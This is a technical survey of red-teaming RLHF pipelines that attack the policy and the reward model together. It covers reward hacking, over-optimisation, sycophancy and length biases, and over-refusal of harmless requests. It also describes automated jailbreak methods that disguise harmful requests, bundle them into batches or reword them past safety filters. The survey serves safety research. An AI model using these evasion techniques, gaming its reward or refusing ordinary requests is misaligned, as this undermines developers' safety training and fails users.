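# Red-teaming RLHF pipelines by attacking the policy and the reward model together

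## How RLHF trains a model to be safe, and what red-teaming tests

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for qualities they cannot define with a rule, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because most people can still read two answers and say which is better. For a language model, RLHF uses two models. The policy is the language model in training, which will answer users. The reward model learns from human preferences to give each prompt and answer a numerical score, and training then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher.

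Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system behave harmfully, in order to measure and fix that behavior. In an RLHF pipeline, red-teamers can target the policy and the reward model. The reward model matters because training will not remove a harmful answer that the reward model scores highly.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the modern form of RLHF to a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of agents playing Atari games and the agents learned from those choices. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard three-stage recipe for language models in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which is what developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text from the web. A newer part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or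 runs the model's code. Safety is difficult to check this way because, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, it is hard to define with a simple algorithm. This is one reason developers still rely on a learned score for safety.

### From a preference pair to a score

The prompt "How do I kill a Linux process?" is harmless because a process is a running program and "kill" is the command that stops it. A pretrained model tends to continue a text instead of replying to it, so before RLHF proper, the developer fine-tunes the model on example questions with good answers. InstructGPT's developers used roughly 10,000 such examples.

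The fine-tuned model writes more than one answer to the prompt. Suppose answer A explains how to look up the process's number and pass it to the kill command, while answer B refuses to help harm anything. A human rater marks A as better. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair. The InstructGPT team collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts. People still do this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes workers engaged through outside platforms who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

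When a prompt asks for help with a crime, raters normally mark the refusal as better. At this stage, safety is defined only by such comparisons. The reward model has to learn the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers from pairs in which raters preferred the cautious answer and pairs in which they preferred the other one, because the data contain no list of forbidden answers.

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

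$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the average of the following loss over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is then about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. If the scores are reversed, the loss rises to about 2.13, and the resulting update raises A's score and lowers B's. Lambert reports that developers usually make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

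The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 100 fit the rater's choice exactly as well as 2 and 0 or −5 and −7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states formally that the loss supervises only differences within a prompt, so a constant added to all of a prompt's scores can vary from one prompt to the next. An absolute score therefore has no fixed meaning. If one answer to the Linux question scores 8 and one answer to a question about poisons scores 3, the first is not necessarily better or safer. Raw scores may still carry some information across prompts, since the same network, with the same parameters, produces them all, but the loss does not guarantee this.

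*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that using the scores as a safety test, for example by blocking every answer below some threshold, requires a separate calibration step. This step converts scores into probabilities that mean the same thing everywhere. A red-teamer who reports that the reward model scores a harmful answer high therefore also needs to give a point of comparison, and the natural one is the score of a safe answer to the same prompt.

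### From a score to a trained policy

In the last step the developer gives the policy a set of prompts (31,000 in InstructGPT's case), the policy writes answers, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

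The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$. The second is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows large when the policy gives high probability to answers that are very unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

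Developers keep the policy near the reference model for two reasons. First, the starting model already has abilities that they do not want to lose. Second, the reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how often such models misjudge answers unlike those in their training data. A policy that stays near the reference model is less likely to produce such answers.

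The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers to the Linux question, the reference model gives A 40% of the time, and A scores 2 points above B. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A about 83% of the time. A weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ raises this to 97%, and a strong one of $\beta = 4$ leaves it at 52%.

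The same formula shows why the floating constant in the scores doesn't affect training. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt multiplies every probability by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ cancels. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes this invariance and adds that scaling the scores does change the balance between reward and penalty. In the example, doubling the gap between A and B has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The scores therefore affect the policy only through the gaps between them, though the constant still misleads people who read the scores. If the reward model had the gap backwards, with B 2 points above A, then even with the optimisation working exactly as designed, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ would refuse this harmless question about 92% of the time.

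A real language model has too many possible answers to list, so developers cannot compute the exact solution. Training instead approaches it in small steps with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO makes an answer more likely if it scores higher than a second learned network predicted, and less likely if it scores lower. It also clips each update so that one batch of answers cannot move the policy far. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so it does not need the second network.

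Some pipelines have no reward model to attack. Direct Preference Optimization, published in 2023, and its many successors fit the policy to the preference pairs without training a separate reward model. Other pipelines keep the reward model but replace the human raters with an AI system. Wang and colleagues observe that the score then inherits that system's blind spots.

### When a higher score is not a better answer

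The reward model measures something different from what the developer wants. Wang and colleagues write the developer's goal as a true objective $r^{*}$, which nobody observes directly, and the reward model's score as a proxy $\tilde{r}$, which training maximises. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its proxy score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of answering better. If raters tended to choose the longer of two answers, a policy could gain points on the Linux question by padding the same two commands with paragraphs of confident explanation. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

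Reward hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward can keep scoring well on new prompts, because it has become better at satisfying the reward model. Lambert describes a typical run in which the training score keeps climbing while the quality that people care about peaks and then declines. A stronger KL penalty delays the decline. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF, because a learned reward model can only approximate what people want. That seems right of the method in general, but it leaves open how large the errors are in any given pipeline and whether a developer can find the worst of them in time.

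### Searching for failures

Red-teaming began as manual work, with people trying to talk a model into harmful answers, and the crowd workers described in Anthropic's system card still do it. But people are slow and expensive, and a language model accepts an unlimited variety of prompts, so much current research automates the search. A language model called the attacker model writes the test inputs. Another language model, called the judge and separate from the policy, rates how harmful each answer is in place of a human rater.

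*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) probes the policy and the reward model together. An attacker model writes a deceptive prompt and two answers to it, one harmful and one safe. The policy answers the prompt, and a judge rates that answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful). The reward model scores the two prepared answers, which shows whether it ranks the safe one higher. Testing the policy takes only a prompt, but testing the reward model also requires an answer for it to score. One prompt can expose a fault in either model or in both.

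The judge and the reward model are easy to confuse because both take in an answer and return a number. The reward model's score changes the policy during training. The judge rates the answer on a scale with a fixed meaning, and researchers use that rating to check the reward model's score.

Red-teaming here means looking for bad inputs to a finished pipeline. It differs from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the training data to make the resulting pipeline faulty.

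A model that refused every request would pass any test that only counts harmful answers, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In a well-known example reproduced by Lambert, an early chat model declined to explain how to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Claude 2.1, released in 2023, refused a similar question about stopping Python programs on a server. Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF alone for these replies. The developers' guidelines for the training data and the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before each conversation also shaped them.

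Such refusals have become less common, but the trade-off remains. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor on coding tests related to cyberattacks, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Liang and colleagues check for the same side effect with XSTest, a collection of prompts that includes harmless requests with alarming wording.

### Who checks the reward model

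In the standard pipeline, human judgment enters at the beginning, when raters compare pairs of answers. By the last step, the policy is writing new answers in large numbers. In the basic recipe, the reward model scores these answers in place of a rater, and no person reads them before they change the policy. The KL penalty restrains the policy, but it measures distance from the reference model rather than harm, so it helps preserve the reference model's bad habits as well as its good ones. Many products add a filter that screens prompts and answers. The filter may stop a harmful answer from reaching a user, but it does not correct the policy that wrote it. Liang and colleagues therefore call an imperfect reward model a potential "single point of failure".

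## How the policy and the reward model come to fail on the same input

An imperfect reward model does little damage as long as the policy doesn't produce the answers that the reward model scores wrongly. The damage therefore depends on both whether the policy answers a prompt harmfully and whether the reward model scores a harmful answer above a safe one, which gives four possible outcomes for each prompt.

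| | Reward model scores the safe answer higher | Reward model scores the harmful answer higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy answers safely** | No failure | Reward-only failure |
| **Policy answers harmfully** | Policy-only failure | Joint failure |

Suppose the prompt is a request for a plan to defraud a bank's customers. The safe answer is a refusal, and the harmful answer is a usable plan.

In a policy-only failure, the policy writes the plan and the reward model scores it below the refusal. Training on this prompt makes the plan less likely, so RLHF can correct the failure with the existing reward model. The failure can remain in a finished model if none of the training prompts were similar to this one.

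In a reward-only failure, the policy refuses, although the reward model would have scored the harmful plan higher than the refusal. The user gets a safe answer, and training may not push the policy toward the plan, because the reward model scores only what the policy writes. The danger is that the policy will eventually write the plan and training will reinforce it.

In a joint failure, the policy writes the plan and the reward model scores it above the refusal. Further RLHF with the same reward model makes the plan more likely. Liang and colleagues sort their findings into the same three failure types and use the type to decide which model to repair.

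The same prompt can fall into different cells on different tests, because a policy samples its answers at random. It may decline the fraud request 99 times and comply once. A single test would then probably record a reward-only failure, while all hundred tests would reveal a joint failure. How much this matters depends on how training changes the frequency of the compliant answer.

### How far a reward error moves the policy

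The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Write $h$ for the harmful answer and $s$ for the safe one. Dividing the solution for $h$ by the solution for $s$ removes the rescaling factor $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(h\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(s\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,h)-r(x,s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

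Training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by a factor that depends only on the score gap and the KL coefficient $\beta$.

Suppose these are the only two answers, the reference model gives the harmful one 1% of the time, and $\beta = 0.5$. The starting odds of the harmful answer are 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. If the reward model correctly scores the harmful answer 2 points below the safe one, these odds are multiplied by $e^{-4}$, about 0.018, and the harmful answer's probability falls to about 0.02%. If the reward model wrongly scores it 2 points above, the odds are multiplied by $e^{4}$, about 55, and the probability rises to about 36%. Reversing the sign of the gap changes the odds by a factor of nearly 3,000.

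The starting probability matters as much as the error. The next table holds the error constant, with the harmful answer scored 2 points too high relative to the safe one, and varies the other two quantities.

| Harmful answer under the reference model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 97% |
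| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 0.3% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, a reward error that raises a one-in-a-million answer to only about one in 18,000 would make a one-in-ten answer the policy's usual reply. A reward error therefore does much harm only when the policy already gives the misjudged answer fairly often, and an adversarial prompt can make that answer more frequent. For example, a policy that almost never answers a blunt request for a fraud plan may answer a disguised version one time in ten. If the reward model misjudges the plan in both settings, training on the disguised prompt does far more harm than training on the blunt one.

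Real training depends even more directly on which answers the policy can reach, because it learns from samples. If the algorithm draws four answers to a prompt, an answer with 1% probability appears in about 4% of such groups. In the other 96%, the reward model never scores that answer, so its error doesn't affect the update for that prompt. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compare two training runs from the same starting policy, one with the true reward and one with a reward that is wrong on a set of improbable answers. They prove that the two policies stay close even when every possible answer contributes to each update, because an answer's contribution scales with its own probability.

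The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt and no KL penalty. Its guarantee also weakens during training, because the starting probability needed to guarantee a given closeness shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that the policy can't reach early in a run may become reachable later.

Shang and colleagues identify another kind of error that usually does no harm, in which an answer's score is wrong but still below the policy's average score at the start of training. Training generally does not move probability towards such an answer. The KL-regularised solution has a similar cut-off, since an answer gains probability only if its score exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, a kind of weighted average of all the answers' scores. A reward model can therefore rank a fraud plan above one clumsy refusal without making the plan more likely, if the policy has higher-scoring refusals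 available. A test that compares one harmful answer with one safe answer will still count this as a reward error.

Some reward model errors do harm even when the bad answer never gets the highest score. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can keep giving a common answer with a middling score for a very long time instead of better but rarer ones. A vague, partly harmful reply could have this effect if the reward model scored it just under a clear refusal. The standard measure of a reward model, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, counts every wrong ranking equally, so it misses differences in how much harm the errors do. When the team weighted errors by the harm they were expected to do to a given starting policy, their measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

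### Why separate tests cannot measure the overlap

Suppose a developer tests a policy on 1,000 prompts and finds that it gives harmful answers to 100 of them. A second team tests the reward model on the same prompts and finds 100 on which it scores a harmful answer higher than a safe one. Both models could fail on anywhere from none of the same prompts to all 100. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on about 10 prompts, or 1% of the total.

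In general, if the policy fails on a share $a$ of prompts and the reward model on a share $b$, the joint share $c$ satisfies

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\; c\;\le\;\min(a,b).$$

The two failure rates don't determine how much the failures overlap within these limits, but the amount of overlap matters a lot to the developer. If there is none, the reward model gives the right signal on every prompt where the policy fails, so more RLHF should help. If the overlap is complete, the reward model gives the wrong signal on all of those prompts.

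Benchmarks add to the difficulty because they tend to test the two models on different material. HarmBench collects harmful requests for a policy to answer, and RewardBench collects pairs of answers for a reward model to rank. Scores from the two benchmarks cannot show how often both models fail on the same input. A joint test can also hide this overlap if it reports only a total. Liang and colleagues found some type of failure in 63.5% of their attempts but do not break that figure down by type, so joint failures could make up any part of it.

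Independence is a poor default assumption because some prompts are harder than others, for people as well as for models. Suppose each model fails on 90% of the 100 most deceptive prompts and on about 1% of the other 900. Each model's overall failure rate is still about 10%. But even if the two models fail independently within each group, both fail on about 81 of the 1,000 prompts, eight times as many as under full independence. This overlap arises without either model influencing the other, and in a real pipeline the two also have a common history.

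### Shared origins

The reward model and the policy usually start from the same fine-tuned model, so they begin with the same knowledge and gaps. If the pretrained model represents a disguised fraud request much like an ordinary business request, the policy may answer it and the reward model may approve the answer for the same reason.

Reward models carry traces of the language models they come from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), researchers scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer to a prompt and examined the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. These differed systematically between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, two families of openly available language models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of preference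 data.

Developers also have a reason to keep the two models related. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy share a base model. They suspect that familiar style explains part of this. To test for an effect of style, they measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, compared with the others, and correlated the results with scores from five reward models. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for particular language models. A policy whose style suits the reward model could therefore receive inflated scores whatever the content of its answers.

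The policy and the reward model in ARES both come from the Qwen3 family, so this cause may apply there. The evidence for it is still indirect. Inherited values and style preferences make shared safety errors plausible, but neither study measured whether a policy and a reward model with the same base fail on the same harmful requests.

Preference data are another common source of failure in both models. The fine-tuned model usually writes the answers that raters compare, so the data contain few examples of answers it rarely writes. If the developer also collected no prompts of a certain kind, the reward model has no comparisons to learn from for those prompts, and the policy is unlikely to have been trained to decline them.

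Batch prompting, which bundles several questions into one prompt, seems to be a gap of this sort. Businesses use it to save on computing costs. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models which reliably refused a harmful question on its own often answered it when it came with harmless ones. They then used four public reward models to score three ways of responding: refusing everything, refusing only the harmful question, and answering everything.

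As the number of harmless questions grew, the safe responses' lead over the harmful one shrank in all four reward models. Beyond a certain number, answering everything scored higher than refusing everything. That reversal is ambiguous, because refusing everything is also unhelpful to someone with several legitimate questions. The comparison with the ideal response, which refuses only the harmful question, is more informative. Its lead shrank even where it stayed ahead.

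By the definition in the table of outcomes, a reward model that still ranks the ideal response first has not failed. But in the formula for the odds, the size of the reward gap matters as well as its sign. At $\beta = 0.5$, a 2-point lead for the safe answer divides the odds of the harmful one by about 55, while a half-point lead divides them by only 2.7. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly but with gaps too small to correct the policy, and a count of correct rankings would not show this.

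The unfamiliar format alone does not seem to explain the shrinking gap. When Kim and colleagues kept the format fixed, the gap still varied with the amount and arrangement of harmful content. A more serious limitation is that the four reward models were stand-ins for the ones the tested models' developers had used, which are not public. The study shows that policies and reward models can weaken on the same inputs, but it therefore can't establish that the weak reward signal caused the harmful answers.

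### Training towards the errors

Even if the two models began with unrelated weaknesses, training would make them fail on the same inputs. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 1,000 prompts, and the reward model is wrong about 100 of these prompts, chosen at random, by the same 2 points as before. Before training, a policy that answers each prompt once will give about 10 harmful answers, and the reward model will wrongly approve about one.

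Training the policy to the exact optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ lowers the expected number of harmful answers from 9 to about 0.2 on the 900 prompts that the reward model judges correctly, but raises it from 1 to about 36 on the 100 that it misjudges. The overall rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 3.6%, and more than 99% of them are now joint failures. This happens even though the reward model is no worse than it was before training.

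Real RLHF runs stop before reaching the optimum and train on only some of the prompts that users will send, so policy-only failures remain in practice. The example still explains why it is reasonable to assume independence before RLHF but not after it.

The classic measurements of this process come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then trained policies to maximise the proxies' scores.

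The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the team found that the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy, including its size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If the curve holds that far, the gold score is back at its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

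Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, then under fairly standard assumptions about the distributions, the true reward still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. A decline in the true reward therefore means that the errors have a structure that optimisation can exploit, or that the noise doesn't meet those assumptions.

More preference data and larger reward models improved the gold score. The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like ending the run early. The team warned that this result could depend on their training settings. The result fits the formula for the odds, where $\beta$ divides the whole score gap, so a stronger penalty weakens the reward model's correct signals along with its mistakes.

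These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era and left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a rule. In their theoretical model, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards. The improvement in true reward can be no larger than about

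$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, the data cannot support further gains, and moving the policy farther only risks over-optimisation. Because this limit is logarithmic, adding data raises it slowly. Increasing $pM$ from a thousand to a million raises the useful distance from about 6.9 to 13.8 and the largest possible gain by about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimised by picking the best of many sampled answers or by reweighting the policy's probabilities, both of which are simpler than a full reinforcement learning run.

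Both studies measure average quality rather than harm. A policy could improve on average while getting worse on a rare class of dangerous requests, and neither curve would show it. The gold model is also a reward model, so it scores any mistake it shares with the proxy as a success.

### Biases that remain in current reward models

Over-optimisation still matters because developers have not removed the errors that a policy can exploit. Fein and colleagues checked five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, for known biases and found that all five still had them.

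Length bias is the most familiar. As expected, an older reward model in the group favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer to a maths problem above a long correct one. The reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with one, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer dropped by 22.6% on average.

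The reward models' bias towards agreeing with the user was harder to remove. The team selected questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward models now favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The team could reduce the biases related to length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list by finding a single direction in the model's internal state that corresponded to each bias and subtracting it. This did not work for agreement, because anything that reduced agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

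These tests used questions with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, so they do not measure approval of harmful content. The result on agreement may still be relevant to red-teaming, because deceptive prompts often rest on a false claim by the user, for instance that a fraud plan is needed for staff training. A reward model that raises its scores for answers that agree with a user's wrong arithmetic might also do so for answers that accept a false justification. If the policy accepts the justification too, both models fail on the same input. The study did not test this conjecture.

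### When the policy defines its own reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) seems to avoid the problem, since it trains no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, arrived at it by solving the formula for the optimal policy backwards, for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

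Any policy is therefore the optimal policy for some reward, called its implicit reward. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers. Putting the rest into the usual loss for a preference pair gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$$

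Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. If the raters wrongly preferred a harmful answer, the loss directly makes that answer more likely, and there is no separately trained reward model that might have scored it correctly.

The policy can still favor an answer that its implicit reward ranks lower, because the reward measures the change in an answer's probability from the reference model, not the probability itself. Suppose the reference model answers a request harmfully 90% of the time and DPO reduces this to 60%. The safe answer's probability rises from 10% to 40%, so its implicit reward is $\beta\log 4$, while the harmful answer's is $\beta\log(2/3)$, which is negative. The implicit reward ranks the safe answer higher, but the policy still gives the harmful one 60% of the time.

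Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, demonstrated an extreme version. They used a preference loss to train a small language model to tell correct from incorrect solutions to a puzzle: find a closed route through a network that visits every point once. The model's implicit reward ranked the correct solution higher in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model could not write a single correct solution. A good score for the implicit reward therefore does not show that the policy behaves well.

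The implicit reward is also usually less accurate than a separately trained reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found this consistently for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit reward's heavy dependence on the particular tokens in an answer. Raising it for one answer may not raise it for a paraphrase, and may even lower it. In their tests, the implicit reward did worse on paraphrased and translated answers but as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. Sensitivity to wording is a drawback for safety because a harmful plan can be worded in many ways.

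Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained policies with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences between answers in place of a gold reward. The results followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. A red-teamer looking for errors in a DPO pipeline's training signal can examine only the policy and the preference data, and needs an outside judge to tell which of the policy's preferences are wrong.

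## Searching for prompts that defeat the policy alone

Most automated red-teaming attacks the policy and uses another model to determine whether an attack worked. In these methods, an attacker model writes a prompt, the policy answers, and a scorer rates how harmful the answer is. The scorer may be a judge or a smaller classifier trained to recognise unsafe content. Its rating influences the attacker's next prompt, and the loop repeats, often thousands of times.

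Write $s(x,y)$ for the scorer's rating of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ for the policy and $A$ for the attacker. The search tries to find

$$\max_{A}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s(x,y)\big].$$

This formula resembles the first term of the RLHF objective, with the attacker in the policy's place. The attacker can exploit errors in $s$ just as a policy exploits errors in its reward. The formula does not include $r$, the reward model used to train the policy.

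An attacker that maximises only the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the scorer counts as harmful, can do well by repeating one prompt that works, but a developer learns little from this. Researchers therefore also report how varied the successful prompts are. Raising one measure tends to lower the other, and methods differ largely in how they balance the two.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test prompts for another. They tried several ways to improve the attacking model, including better examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Later teams developed each of these methods further.

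### Better examples and better training data

The update that takes the least compute changes the examples in the attacker's prompt and leaves its parameters alone. This works because a language model can pick up a task from a few examples. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) starts with a handful of hand-written attack prompts and replaces old ones with new prompts that succeed. If it always replaces the oldest example, the hand-written ones soon disappear and the attacker may drift from its original purpose. A more effective rule scores each example and replaces the weakest. If four examples score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, a new prompt that scores 0.6 replaces the one that scores 0.4. The score can also reward variety, or harmless wording that gets past a filter on prompts.

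FLIRT's main targets were image generators. Using its scoring rule, FLIRT got Stable Diffusion to produce unsafe images in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 33.6% for a baseline from Perez and colleagues that draws its examples once from a large pool. But only 57.1% of FLIRT's prompts were distinct, compared with 97.8% of the baseline's. In the one text test, the best version of FLIRT drew toxic replies from GPT-Neo, a small language model, in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 9.9% for the baseline. A toxic-language classifier scored the replies. GPT-Neo had not been trained with RLHF, so it had no reward model to test.

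Amazon later adapted FLIRT for its own products. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes using it in several languages, in longer conversations, and to look for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

Jiang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Progressive Red Teaming* (APRT), update the attacker's parameters instead. One model expands a stock of harmful requests into new ones, and a second model rewrites each request to hide its purpose. The team trains only the second model, starting with 300 disguised requests that had got past GPT-4o-mini. After each round, they fine-tune it on a selection of its own successes, prioritizing difficult cases.

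Two off-the-shelf models rate the target's answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness. A prompt succeeds only if the answer is rated both unsafe and helpful. The team calls these graders "Reward LLMs", which can be confusing because neither was used to train the target.

Human raters found that APRT drew answers that were both unsafe and useful from Llama 3 8B in 54% of cases. Prompts that had worked on Llama 3 then succeeded in 50% of cases on GPT-4o and 39% on Claude 3.5. Measured success depended heavily on the scorer. By a conventional measure, GCG, an older attack, succeeded in 38.8% of cases on GPT-4o, but the raters found only 1%. The two graders were much closer to the raters in that case, but they undercounted APRT's successes on Claude 3.5, finding 25% against the raters' 39%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the graders become less accurate as attacks grow more sophisticated,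 which is a serious limitation because APRT is designed to make them more sophisticated each round.

### Filling a grid of attacks

Quality-diversity search looks for the best example of each of many kinds instead of a single best example. *Ferret*, by Pala, Toh and colleagues, improves on an earlier quality-diversity method called Rainbow Teaming. Ferret keeps a grid with a row for each category of harm and a column for each style of attack, and every cell holds one prompt.

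At each step, Ferret picks an existing prompt and a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. The chance of choosing a cell with fitness $z$, which lies between 0 and 1, is proportional to $\exp((1-z)/T)$, where the temperature $T$ sets the strength of this preference. At $T=0.5$, a cell with fitness 0.1 is about five times as likely to be chosen as one with fitness 0.9. An attacker model then writes several versions of the chosen prompt to fit the cell's category and style. Ferret drops versions too close to the original and sends the rest to the target. It then discards any versions that fall outside the category and ranks the remainder by how harmful the prompt and the target's answer are. The best one enters the grid if it beats the prompt already there.

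One of the scorers that Pala and colleagues tried for this ranking is a reward model they trained to give higher scores to more harmful exchanges, the reverse of what a developer wants from a reward model in safety training. Ferret uses it only to measure attacks. It doesn't search for harmful answers that this model scores too low, or query the reward model used to train the target.

Success rates depended heavily on the judge, and much of the apparent progress was in satisfying one safety classifier, Llama Guard 2. With that classifier as the judge, Ferret with its reward model succeeded on 95% of prompts against Llama 2 7B, compared with 49% for Rainbow Teaming. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 95% and 92%. Against Llama 3 8B, Ferret led Rainbow Teaming by 94% to 60% under Llama Guard 2 but trailed by 89% to 90% under GPT-4. When Llama Guard 2 also guided the search, the success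 rate against both targets was 100% under Llama Guard 2, but 78% and 76% under GPT-4.

*RedTWIZ* (2025) extends Ferret's grid-based approach to multi-turn conversations, with 100 cells and a focus on malicious code. *FERRET* (2026) is a different multi-turn method with the same name.

### Rewarding the attacker

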